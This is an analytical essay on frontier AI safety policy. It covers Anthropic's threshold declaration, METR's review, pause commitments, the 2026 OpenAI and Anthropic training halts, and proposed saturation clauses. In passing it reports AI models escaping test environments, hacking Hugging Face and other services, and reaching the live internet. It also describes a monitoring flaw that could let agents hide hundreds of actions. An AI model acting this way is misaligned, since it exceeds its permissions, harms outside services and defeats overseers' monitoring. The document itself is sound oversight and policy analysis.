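- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, misconduct by staff or models, and training that departs from the published principles for Claude
- assess systematically how its models behave, partly by studying their inner workings
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them
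- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert

Press accounts from November describe much the same consequences. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* lists broader monitoring of models, stronger infrastructure and more intensive testing.

These requirements are weaker than they sound. The list doesn't require a pause, and it summarises plans from elsewhere in the policy, including the company's safety roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Some of the work was also under way before the declaration. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed the goal of beating its bug bounty on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration and ahead of a January 2027 deadline. That goal concerned safeguards against chemical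 and biological weapons, so meeting it does little to address the dangers of faster AI research.

Anthropic's non-binding recommendations for the whole industry go much further at this threshold. They include preventing even the chief executive from bypassing the rules for internal use of AI. They also include very high standards of evidence, because AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate it.

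The November declaration left some doubt about whether external review was required. Anthropic's full review procedure applies when the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold, but that its newest released model had not. The better reading of version 3.1 is that the full procedure still applied, since that version ties the threshold to the definition of the models that need review and lists external review among the planned measures. But a framework with a threshold for a company's rate of progress should state directly what review is required when the company crosses it.

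### How late the declaration was

The August risk report covers the period up to 15 July, and Anthropic had plausibly already met the threshold by then. METR found that the public report understated the acceleration under way, and the steeper trend in the index had begun nine months earlier, in October 2025. But METR's estimate of 1.9 includes two models that Anthropic finished after July, and AI's contribution had grown over time, so the figure for July alone was probably lower and certainly less precise.

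Even the October estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Treating the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution gives a chance of about 40% to 55%, depending on the distribution's shape, that the true figure is 2 or more. This calculation leaves out the doubts about the index and the baseline. No one can date a crossing from this evidence, and a finding that Anthropic was below the threshold in July would be hardly more secure than a finding that it was above it.

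The uncertainty matters less for a decision about safeguards. In the earlier example, precautionary treatment was justified once the probability of a crossing exceeded 10%, far below 40%. Anthropic didn't need to know whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1 before tightening its security and monitoring.

If Anthropic did meet the threshold by 15 July, it declared this at least 118 days late. At double the old pace, almost eight months' worth of progress would fit into that time. The dates don't show that the delay harmed anyone, or that Anthropic would have protected its systems much better by declaring sooner, since some of the planned measures were already in progress.

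Part of the delay was unavoidable. Suppose models had been gaining one point a month on Anthropic's index and then began to gain two. The newest model would move one point further above the old trend each month. The interval for Claude Mythos 5.1 extended almost 4 points below its estimate, so with that much uncertainty, it would take about four months for a single model's entire interval to be above the old trend. Several models together would show the change sooner, but a company would still need months to distinguish faster progress from a lucky run of results.

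Expectations can be formed earlier, but they can be wrong. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year. The policy also doesn't say how soon the expected doubling must occur. McCandlish said that Anthropic had begun arranging METR's work earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate." If the company already expected the pace to double at some point, it could be said to have met the threshold, read literally, in the spring. A time limit, such as six months, would make the threshold easier to apply.

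Who noticed first is less clear. METR was the first to publish an estimate close to 2 that included the unreleased models, but Anthropic had supplied the scores, internal analyses and forecasts, so it could have done the same calculation and perhaps had. Anthropic also redacted METR's report before publication, so it knew at least some of the findings before 5 November and may have known them when it wrote the warning of 2 November. UA.News reports that Anthropic acknowledged in that prospectus that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not do so in time in future.

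Anthropic's stock market listing may also have prompted the declaration. Its shares were due to start trading on 19 November, nine days after the declaration, and the company ended its first day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Companies have strong legal reasons to disclose important risks to investors before selling them shares. The declaration may have come from METR's findings, new internal results or lawyers preparing the prospectus, and the order of events fits all three. Crediting external review alone with catching the crossing would therefore be a mistake, as would expecting the same result from a company that isn't about to go public.

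With deep access, METR produced an answer in less than three months, sooner than the next regular risk report, due in February 2027, would have. But METR had that access only because Anthropic invited it. Continuous access would help more than another report of the same kind, because a reviewer who follows the index each month doesn't have to reconstruct a year of progress afterwards.

Version 3.1 also usefully suggests adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards. Anthropic could have done this, and an acceleration of 1.5-fold would be a reasonable first threshold. The company had reached that level about six weeks before METR published, by its estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card, and nobody would have had to decide whether 1.9 counts as 2.

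## A pause until the evidence is restored

When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, its policy didn't require it to stop anything. The company had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February. A few months later, it and OpenAI began halting parts of their work anyway, so the events of 2026 are evidence about both promising to pause and actually pausing.

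### Four choices

A developer that commits to a pause has to decide what stops, what triggers the pause, what lifts it and how long it may last.

Which activities a developer should pause depends on where the harm would come from. A novice would get help with a biological weapon from a public product or a stolen copy of the model, so holding back release and guarding the weights covers most of that risk. Neither measure does much about the risk from automated AI research, which happens inside the company. To limit that risk, the developer has to stop using the model for research or stop training its successor. If a model might break out of its training environment, the developer has to stop training it.

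If a company pauses only release, it can still use the model internally, and outsiders lose some evidence about the model's risks. METR, for example, relied partly on weeks of public use when it judged the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. If the company pauses only training, a better scaffold can still make its existing models more capable, as it did with Opus 4.6. A model could therefore cross a threshold during a training pause, and nobody would notice unless testing continued.

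An incident, a test result or the loss of a working test can trigger the pause. The condition for lifting it should be something other people can check, such as a completed trial or a safeguard that has withstood a serious attack. A time limit makes the pause easier to promise, but the developer also has to say what happens if the time runs out before the evidence is available.

### Waiting teaches nobody anything

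If a model has a 20% chance of being above a threshold when a pause starts, and nobody runs a test, the chance is still 20% when the pause ends.

Suppose, as before, that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs 100 and each week of delay costs 1. This time the safeguards don't exist yet and take 15 weeks to build. The good test and the saturated test from the earlier example each take four weeks, and the developer builds the safeguards in the meantime. Leaving out the running cost of the safeguards, the choices compare as follows:

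| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Releases the model at once | 20 |
| Pauses for four weeks, learns nothing, then releases | 24 |
| Pauses for 15 weeks, until the safeguards are ready | 15 |
| Runs the good test and keeps pausing only after a high score | 8 |
| Does the same with the saturated test | 14.7 |

With the good test, the first four weeks add 4 to the total, dangerous models that score low add 1, and the 27% of models that score high wait another 11 weeks, which adds about 3. The saturated test saves almost nothing, because nearly every model scores high and has to wait for the safeguards anyway. The idle pause is the worst choice because it adds a delay without reducing the danger.

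The developer therefore has to name the work it will do during a pause, and that work has to fit within the pause. A planning trial may take a few weeks. A laboratory trial like Hong's takes eight weeks plus recruitment and analysis, and a new benchmark may take six months. A developer that starts building its next benchmark only when the pause begins will need a far longer pause than one that started earlier.

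### Danger shown, or safety no longer shown

A pause is easiest to design when something has gone wrong, because engineers know what to repair and can check the repair. If a model escapes from its test environment, for example, they can find the hole, close it and have other models try to escape.

When a benchmark has saturated, there may be nothing to repair. The model might be safe and the developer still unable to show it. A pause until the uncertainty is resolved could last a very long time. Anthropic was still uncertain about biological risk after nine months of work, including a large randomised trial.

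Such a pause would also start far too often. In the earlier example, 96% of models score high on the saturated test, so a rule that stops training after every high score would stop the training of nearly all models, even though 79% of the high-scoring ones are below the threshold.

In most of these cases, precautionary treatment is less disruptive than a pause, because the developer can apply the safeguards and carry on. That only works if the safeguards exist. A pause for lost evidence is therefore most useful when a developer can't rule out that its model has crossed the next threshold and doesn't have the safeguards ready for such a model.

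### What Anthropic promised, and what is left

Anthropic's 2023 policy made further training conditional on safeguards. The 2024 version relaxed the testing rules but, according to the policy's changelog, kept the "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 2.2 allowed temporary substitutes for missing safeguards but called for a pause in training if the company's security was still inadequate.

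Version 3.0 ended this on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that the old policy had aimed to make its own models acceptably safe whatever its competitors did, whereas society faces the combined risk from all developers. It argued that if one developer paused and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

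An appendix to version 3.0 contains what remains of the promise:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
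| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall protection |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match for the same effort or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises don't cover a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation people worry about most in a race. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

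Version 3.1 affects the appendix indirectly, by clarifying that the AI research threshold concerns the pace of progress and not the productivity of researchers. Anthropic uses the same threshold to define a highly capable model. After the November declaration, the company arguably meets the first half of the first situation, since it expects models that would qualify. The second half is much harder to meet because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic can still pause at any time, but it has promised to do so only in circumstances that may never arise.

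### The case for dropping the pledge

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that voluntary pauses had never been one of his main goals. He had wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to give regulators something to copy and to create agreement about the risks.

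His first argument is that a company gains little by stopping alone. A pause might alert governments if the danger were obvious, but a company may spend years unable to show that risk is either low or high, and a pause during that time could look like a false alarm. He allowed that pausing alone might someday be the best way to warn people, but he didn't want Anthropic to be bound to it.

This argument is persuasive about a pause of several years but much less so about one of several weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic each later halted work unilaterally and went on releasing leading models. The old pledge had no time limit, so Anthropic could have added one instead of removing the pledge.

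Karnofsky's second argument is about incentives. Anthropic's leadership thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff could try long shots that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He also felt that the prospect of such a drastic pause or restriction was distorting the company's risk assessments.

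Saturated tests leave more room for that distortion, and Anthropic's later conduct fits the argument. It declared that a threshold had been crossed nine months after it removed the pledge, when the declaration no longer threatened to stop its work. The stock market listing could explain the declaration equally well. Removing the consequence also makes the declaration less useful, and an outside judge could reduce the distortion while keeping the consequence in place.

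The third argument is that the thresholds turned out to be unclear. Karnofsky thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross when the evidence was already strong enough to persuade governments but the risk was not yet significant. The experience with Opus 4 supports him. But unclear capability thresholds are a reason to choose other triggers that a company can recognise without knowing exactly how capable its model is, such as an escape, a failed security test or a plan to let models do research without supervision.

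### The case against

Critics saw this as a broken promise. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

A company can have the right to revise a promise and still be unfair to people who relied on it. METR's original proposal in 2023 included an escape clause for a company whose competitors rushed ahead, but the company was supposed to state openly that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic removed the pledge before that situation arose, so it never had to make such a statement. It broke no rule, but its critics can reasonably call the change unfair.

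They also argued that Anthropic had given up the only commitment with any force. The pledge had force while the required safeguards were achievable. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate on making Anthropic's models harder to trick into giving dangerous biological help, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But he says the urgency disappeared when the company turned to the next tier, whose goals were daunting and abstract.

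The pledge therefore seems to have worked as a deadline for building safeguards, and it never had to trigger a pause. A pledge with a limited pause and achievable conditions might still have served as a deadline. Its replacement gives the company much more discretion. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, uses the phrase "a pledge that never has to be kept" in a similar complaint about another Anthropic promise, to slow down if every rival did the same.

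### The halts of 2026

Two events led to OpenAI's first halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Early evidence then emerged that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI insisted in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that it wasn't simply reacting to the breach.

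Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer while OpenAI used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behaviour. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

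The second halt began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October. It disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

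OpenAI has therefore resumed training, but without live internet access, so models practise on stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but does not describe those safeguards.

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and the need to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour.

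Anthropic paused some of its training environments in the summer, around the time it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had also moved pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that this delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

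| Halt | What stopped | Why | What ends it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra was Critical | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A model reached the internet | Break-out tests and repairs | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Unauthorised behaviour | The company's own standards | Open |
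| Anthropic, next model | Pre-training | Security and alignment below a new, higher standard | The company's satisfaction | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Completion of training | The passing of time | 14 days |

Saturation alone triggered none of these halts. Astra comes closest, because OpenAI paused work when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, but that pause followed large observed gains in ability and a real attack. Anthropic's delay preceded its declaration about AI research. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a stock market filing of 26 October, two weeks before the declaration.

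The halts show that companies can stop quickly when they see a specific danger. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop because its tests had become uninformative, although Anthropic's decision to delay without an incident prompting it is encouraging.

It is also hard to know when to end a pause. OpenAI spent August strengthening its research environments, but a model still got out in September. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

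### Two weeks or three months

Anthropic has a rule that creates a small, regular pause. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company won't use it for research on improving future models' capabilities (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Work on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait.

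The rule is attractive because it needs no capability test. A saturated benchmark can't prevent the wait from starting, though a dispute about whether a model advances the frontier could. But the wait ends regardless of what anyone finds, unless the company adds a condition.

Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some expert probing. METR took 11 weeks to study Anthropic's progress, and Hong's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory. Both studies are too long for a 14-day window but would fit into 90 days, although Hong's would barely fit once recruitment and analysis are included.

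A pause also has a limited effect on the pace of progress. Suppose new frontier models arrive six weeks apart, and each can be built only with the help of the one before. A two-week wait would stretch the cycle to eight weeks and slow progress by 25%. Waits of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 59% to 68%. The real effects would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

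Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the capabilities he fears. The waits would then add up to 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's recommendation. His criticism is fair if the purpose is to prevent a runaway acceleration, but two weeks of guaranteed testing time is still better than none.

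### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in launching models. Neither phrase comes with a figure. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker* warns against reading much into the rise, because an index provider was adding the stock at that day's close and many funds had to buy it.

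The loss of competitive position is easier to estimate. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company leads by three months, halting all its progress for six weeks would halve that lead. Delaying only pre-training would reduce the lead by less, since the company can keep improving and selling its existing models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, after the delay had begun.

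Holding back a release can require a larger sacrifice. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release between February and June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic has also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

Pauses can hold up safety research too, because it uses the same models and computers. OpenAI's security rules stopped so much work that the company had to decide what to move to the new environments first, and it prioritized safety and alignment research. Exempting such work from a pause makes sense, but someone has to decide which research qualifies. For example, a better way of getting a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful for building its successor.

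However, a pause can free people for work they had been putting off. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The number of issues is hard to interpret without knowing their severity, and Anthropic could have moved the staff without delaying a model. But a delay makes it easier to spare staff, and OpenAI's September tests found flaws that the company hadn't known about. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so fixing it also protected other people.

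Whether this was worth a six-week delay depends on how much harm the extra security prevents. Under the expected-loss rule, a company that values six weeks at 6 in the earlier units should delay if the security work lowers the chance of a loss of 100 by more than 6 percentage points. If the loss would be 10,000, the work only has to lower the chance by more than 0.06 percentage points. Short pauses are therefore easy to justify for catastrophic risks, as long as the company uses them for work that reduces the risk even slightly.

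### Competitors who don't stop

The strongest objection to a longer pause is that someone less careful will take the lead. Roger Dearnaley illustrates this with numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which quotes the announcement. A company might think things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only 60% if anyone else in the race does. It would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

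Suppose also that a pause by everyone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. If the company stops and its competitors join with probability q, the chance, in percent, is 90q + 60(1 − q). This exceeds 80 only if q is more than two-thirds. A company that expects to stop alone should therefore carry on, although it would prefer a joint pause to either carrying on or stopping alone.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, every company may believe that it is the 80% company and its competitors are the 60% ones, in which case all of them carry on and at least some are wrong. Second, stopping doesn't necessarily mean losing the race. A company that leads by three months and stops for six weeks is still ahead, so the argument applies only to pauses that use up the lead.

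People disagree about the longer pauses mainly because they disagree about how much time safety will take. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might develop it first and the technology has great benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

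Restoring lost evidence is a smaller task than making superhuman AI safe. It requires a new benchmark, a trial or a tested safeguard, which takes months. A pause of that length fits within a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers, but it could erase an American company's lead over its domestic competitors. A company can therefore take a short pause alone, but a pause of 3 to 6 months would be much easier to sustain if the leading American companies all took part.

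Such coordination has some support. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking for the means to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter doesn't commit anyone to using those means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, before an international agreement.

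Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers adjusting the speed of development to stopping it. He thinks halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. That could happen if companies stockpiled chips during a pause and then used them all at once, making models improve too fast for tests to keep up. Resuming development in steps would reduce this risk.

### A pause short enough to promise

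A workable commitment would apply when a developer lacks the safeguards a threshold requires and can't rule out that its model has crossed it. The developer would stop only the activity that creates the risk. For a biological threshold, that activity is releasing the model, and for an automated AI research threshold, it is using the newest model to build the next one. Testing and safety research would continue, under security strict enough for a model that has crossed the threshold.

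Incidents need a separate, faster trigger. OpenAI already has one. When its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A false alarm usually causes little disruption because the pause covers a single activity.

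Ninety days would be a reasonable limit on a pause for lost evidence. It is the upper end of Amodei's proposed wait, and long enough for an outside review like METR's or a planning trial. Before the pause starts, the developer should name the test and the result that would end the pause early. A benchmark that takes six months to build won't be ready in time unless work on it began before the old one stopped being informative, so the limit gives the developer a reason to start early enough.

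The hardest choice is what to allow on day 91 if the evidence is still missing. A developer can wait out a pause that ends automatically, but barring all work until the evidence is restored would turn the commitment into the open-ended pledge that Anthropic abandoned. OpenAI's approach in August is a middle course, in which smaller training runs go ahead under the new safeguards while the largest one waits for their results.

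## Who declares saturation and what holds a developer to its commitment

A developer starts a pause, a new benchmark or an uplift trial only after someone declares that the old test no longer works. Usually the developer makes that declaration, and it also pays for whatever follows. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the AI research threshold by 15 July, although Anthropic had concluded that they hadn't. Both thought the risk of a catastrophe was low and disagreed only about whether the models had crossed the threshold, which was Anthropic's decision under the policy.

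A company can also escape a commitment by rewriting it. In the units of the earlier examples, the company loses 10 by applying the safeguards. If it would lose only 2 in bad publicity by weakening the text, it saves 8. A notice period would remove most of this temptation. Suppose a weaker text takes effect only after 90 days, and until then the company must either apply the safeguards or hold the model back and lose 1 a week. It would lose about 13 by waiting, so it does better to apply the safeguards.

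### The parts of a saturation clause

A clause that others can enforce needs five parts. The last column gives examples for a benchmark like CoBench, with its 85% mark.

| Part | Wording that leaves it to the company | Wording that others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "When our evaluations are no longer informative" | Any new model scores 85% or more, or six months pass without an outside check of the test |
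| Decision-maker | "We will determine" | The company or a named outside evaluator, whichever declares it first |
| Deadline | "Promptly" | 30 days from the day the score comes in |
| Default | None | The company treats the threshold as crossed |
| Publication | "In a future report" | The score, the date, the decision and any dissent, within a week |

The trigger should not require anyone to judge how dangerous the model is, since the test was supposed to support that judgement. A time limit is useful in case the trigger fails. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required a full assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, because the company could not measure their effect.

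Who can declare saturation matters most when the company and the evaluator disagree. Suppose the company recognises a saturated test 50% of the time and an outside evaluator does so 70% of the time, independently of each other. They catch 85% of saturated tests if either can declare saturation, but only 35% if both must agree. If each also wrongly declares a good test saturated 10% of the time, again independently, letting either decide loses 19% of good tests, compared with 1% when both must agree. The extra false alarms are usually acceptable, because a false alarm leads to safeguards the model may not need, whereas missing a saturated test can leave a dangerous model without them.

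The deadline has to run from an event the company can't postpone. Anthropic has 30 days to analyse a riskier internal model, but the 30 days begin only when the company determines that the model is riskier, which it may never do.

Version 2.1 also had the right default, which was to take precautions when the evidence was inconclusive. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no equivalent and does not require any particular safeguard in that case.

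The archive of Anthropic's safety roadmap is a good format for publication. For the goal of beating the bug bounty, it keeps the original wording, the date Anthropic set the goal, the target date and the outcome. A similar page for tests would let readers see whether a company had changed a threshold after a model reached it.

### The lapses of 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its first policy in four ways. Two were the late tests and the missing prompting techniques described earlier. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, although the text could be read as requiring an update. In one domain, it hadn't designed its tests to demonstrate the required safety buffer.

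The buffer was meant to leave a sixfold gap in effective compute between a model that triggered a warning and a dangerous one. The company retested after every fourfold increase, so a model just below the warning level at one test should still have been below the dangerous level at the next. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At double that pace, it lasts about five months, less than the six that can now pass between risk reports.

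Anthropic said that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because models were improving smoothly, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later. Its new policy replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement to estimate informally how much a model's results would improve with further development.

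A test finished three days late hardly matters, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. The missing buffer was more serious because it was the part of the policy that covered how much more capable a model that passed might become before its next test. Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by changing or clarifying the policy's text, and to the other by tracking gaps in its methods. One of the two lessons it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility.

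The same update dropped tests specified in advance, on the grounds that the most accurate tests changed too often. Critics objected that the trigger now depended on the chief executive accepting an argument rather than on a score. The first policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, so the change was smaller than this objection implies. But it did set a threshold for autonomy that outsiders could have checked, under which a model that passed at least half the tasks would trigger a response.

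In another, less noticed change in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The point about levels is fair, but the old commitment was the closest thing the policy had to a duty to prepare harder tests in advance. Less than a year later, most of the company's automated tests for AI research had saturated.

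### Thresholds that move as models approach

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by amending a footnote. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. It now excludes all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards everywhere was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway, and Anthropic's AI research threshold at the time concerned sabotage by the model itself. The argument is reasonable, though a single thief could have the same effect by posting the weights online. Anthropic first applied the standard to a model that same month, so a sceptic would conclude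 that it had weakened the standard because it couldn't meet it. In its changelog, Anthropic explained why it thought the wider standard was unnecessary, but not whether it could have met it.

Anthropic then revised its thresholds three times in 2026. The AI research threshold in version 3.0 could be read as concerning either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1, in April, specified the pace of progress. Anthropic called the change minor on its policy page but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

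Version 3.3, in May, changed the higher biological threshold from help for state weapons programmes to a well-funded team's ability to replace a leading specialist. Anthropic's only public explanation is that the new version better tracks "the threat model of concern." The team no longer has to belong to a state, but the weapon has to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19, so the new threshold isn't obviously easier or harder to meet. The change makes old evidence less useful, because a trial that measured help to one group is weak evidence about help to the other. A company can therefore make a test uninformative by changing the threshold the test is meant to assess.

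Version 3.4, in July, made the AI research threshold harder to meet. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI, and AI keeps it steady, then AI has doubled the rate of progress. Under version 3.4 this doesn't count, because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic said that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and that there is less reason to expect this when the pace is steady. That makes sense as a warning of runaway progress, but a company in that position would already depend on AI for half its progress, and this part of the threshold doesn't cover that dependence.

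| Date | Change | What the company was facing |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests early | Release of Opus 4, less than two months away |
| 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | First use of that standard, the same month |
| 24 February 2026 | No pledge to pause | Opus 4.6 in the "gray zone" for AI research |
| 26 May 2026 | Higher biological threshold revised | Benchmarks for that threshold largely saturated |
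| 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold harder to meet | A risk report covering the period to 15 July |

These dates don't prove that Anthropic changed its rules to avoid them. Companies release models so often that almost any amendment will come shortly before a release. People also tend to discover that a definition is unclear when they first have to apply it, and Anthropic said that the AI research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Some amendments made the policy stricter, such as version 3.4, which also required the company to disclose its redactions. But a reader can't tell an honest correction from a convenient one if both take effect just before the decision they influence.

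The amendment procedure does little to hold Anthropic to its commitments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the same person can interpret a rule, propose to change it and decide whether the company has met it.

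Nathan Calvin, an AI policy worker and critic of AI companies, lists the loss of unilateral commitments among his reasons for asking what Anthropic stands for. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, summarises Amodei's reply as defending the changes on grounds of flexibility. Amodei also pointed to costly choices that no rule had required, such as biological filters so strict that competitors use them as a selling point. Such choices are evidence of good intentions, but they don't let anyone know what the company will do next time, as a commitment is meant to.

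Other developers' frameworks are flexible too. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. In the same version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It began its 2026 rewrite only when Astra was approaching a level for which the old text listed no safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added lower, tracked levels, which create earlier triggers. A notice period like the one described above would suit all three companies, with an exception for amendments that only tighten the rules.

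### What Anthropic's Trust can do

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, in April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review, public or private, of all or part of a risk report. It also required that the Trust approve the choice of reviewers and that the company brief the Trust regularly.

The Trust can also decide by itself that a report is significantly redacted, which is one condition for a compulsory external review. But a review is compulsory only if the company also concludes that a model has crossed its AI research threshold. The Trust can request a review without that conclusion, though it had not done so by the time of the August report.

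The Trust can't declare a test saturated or a threshold crossed, and the board only has to consult it about amendments. Giving it the power to declare saturation would be a small formal change, but its members would need technical advice independent of the company's management. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could provide it.

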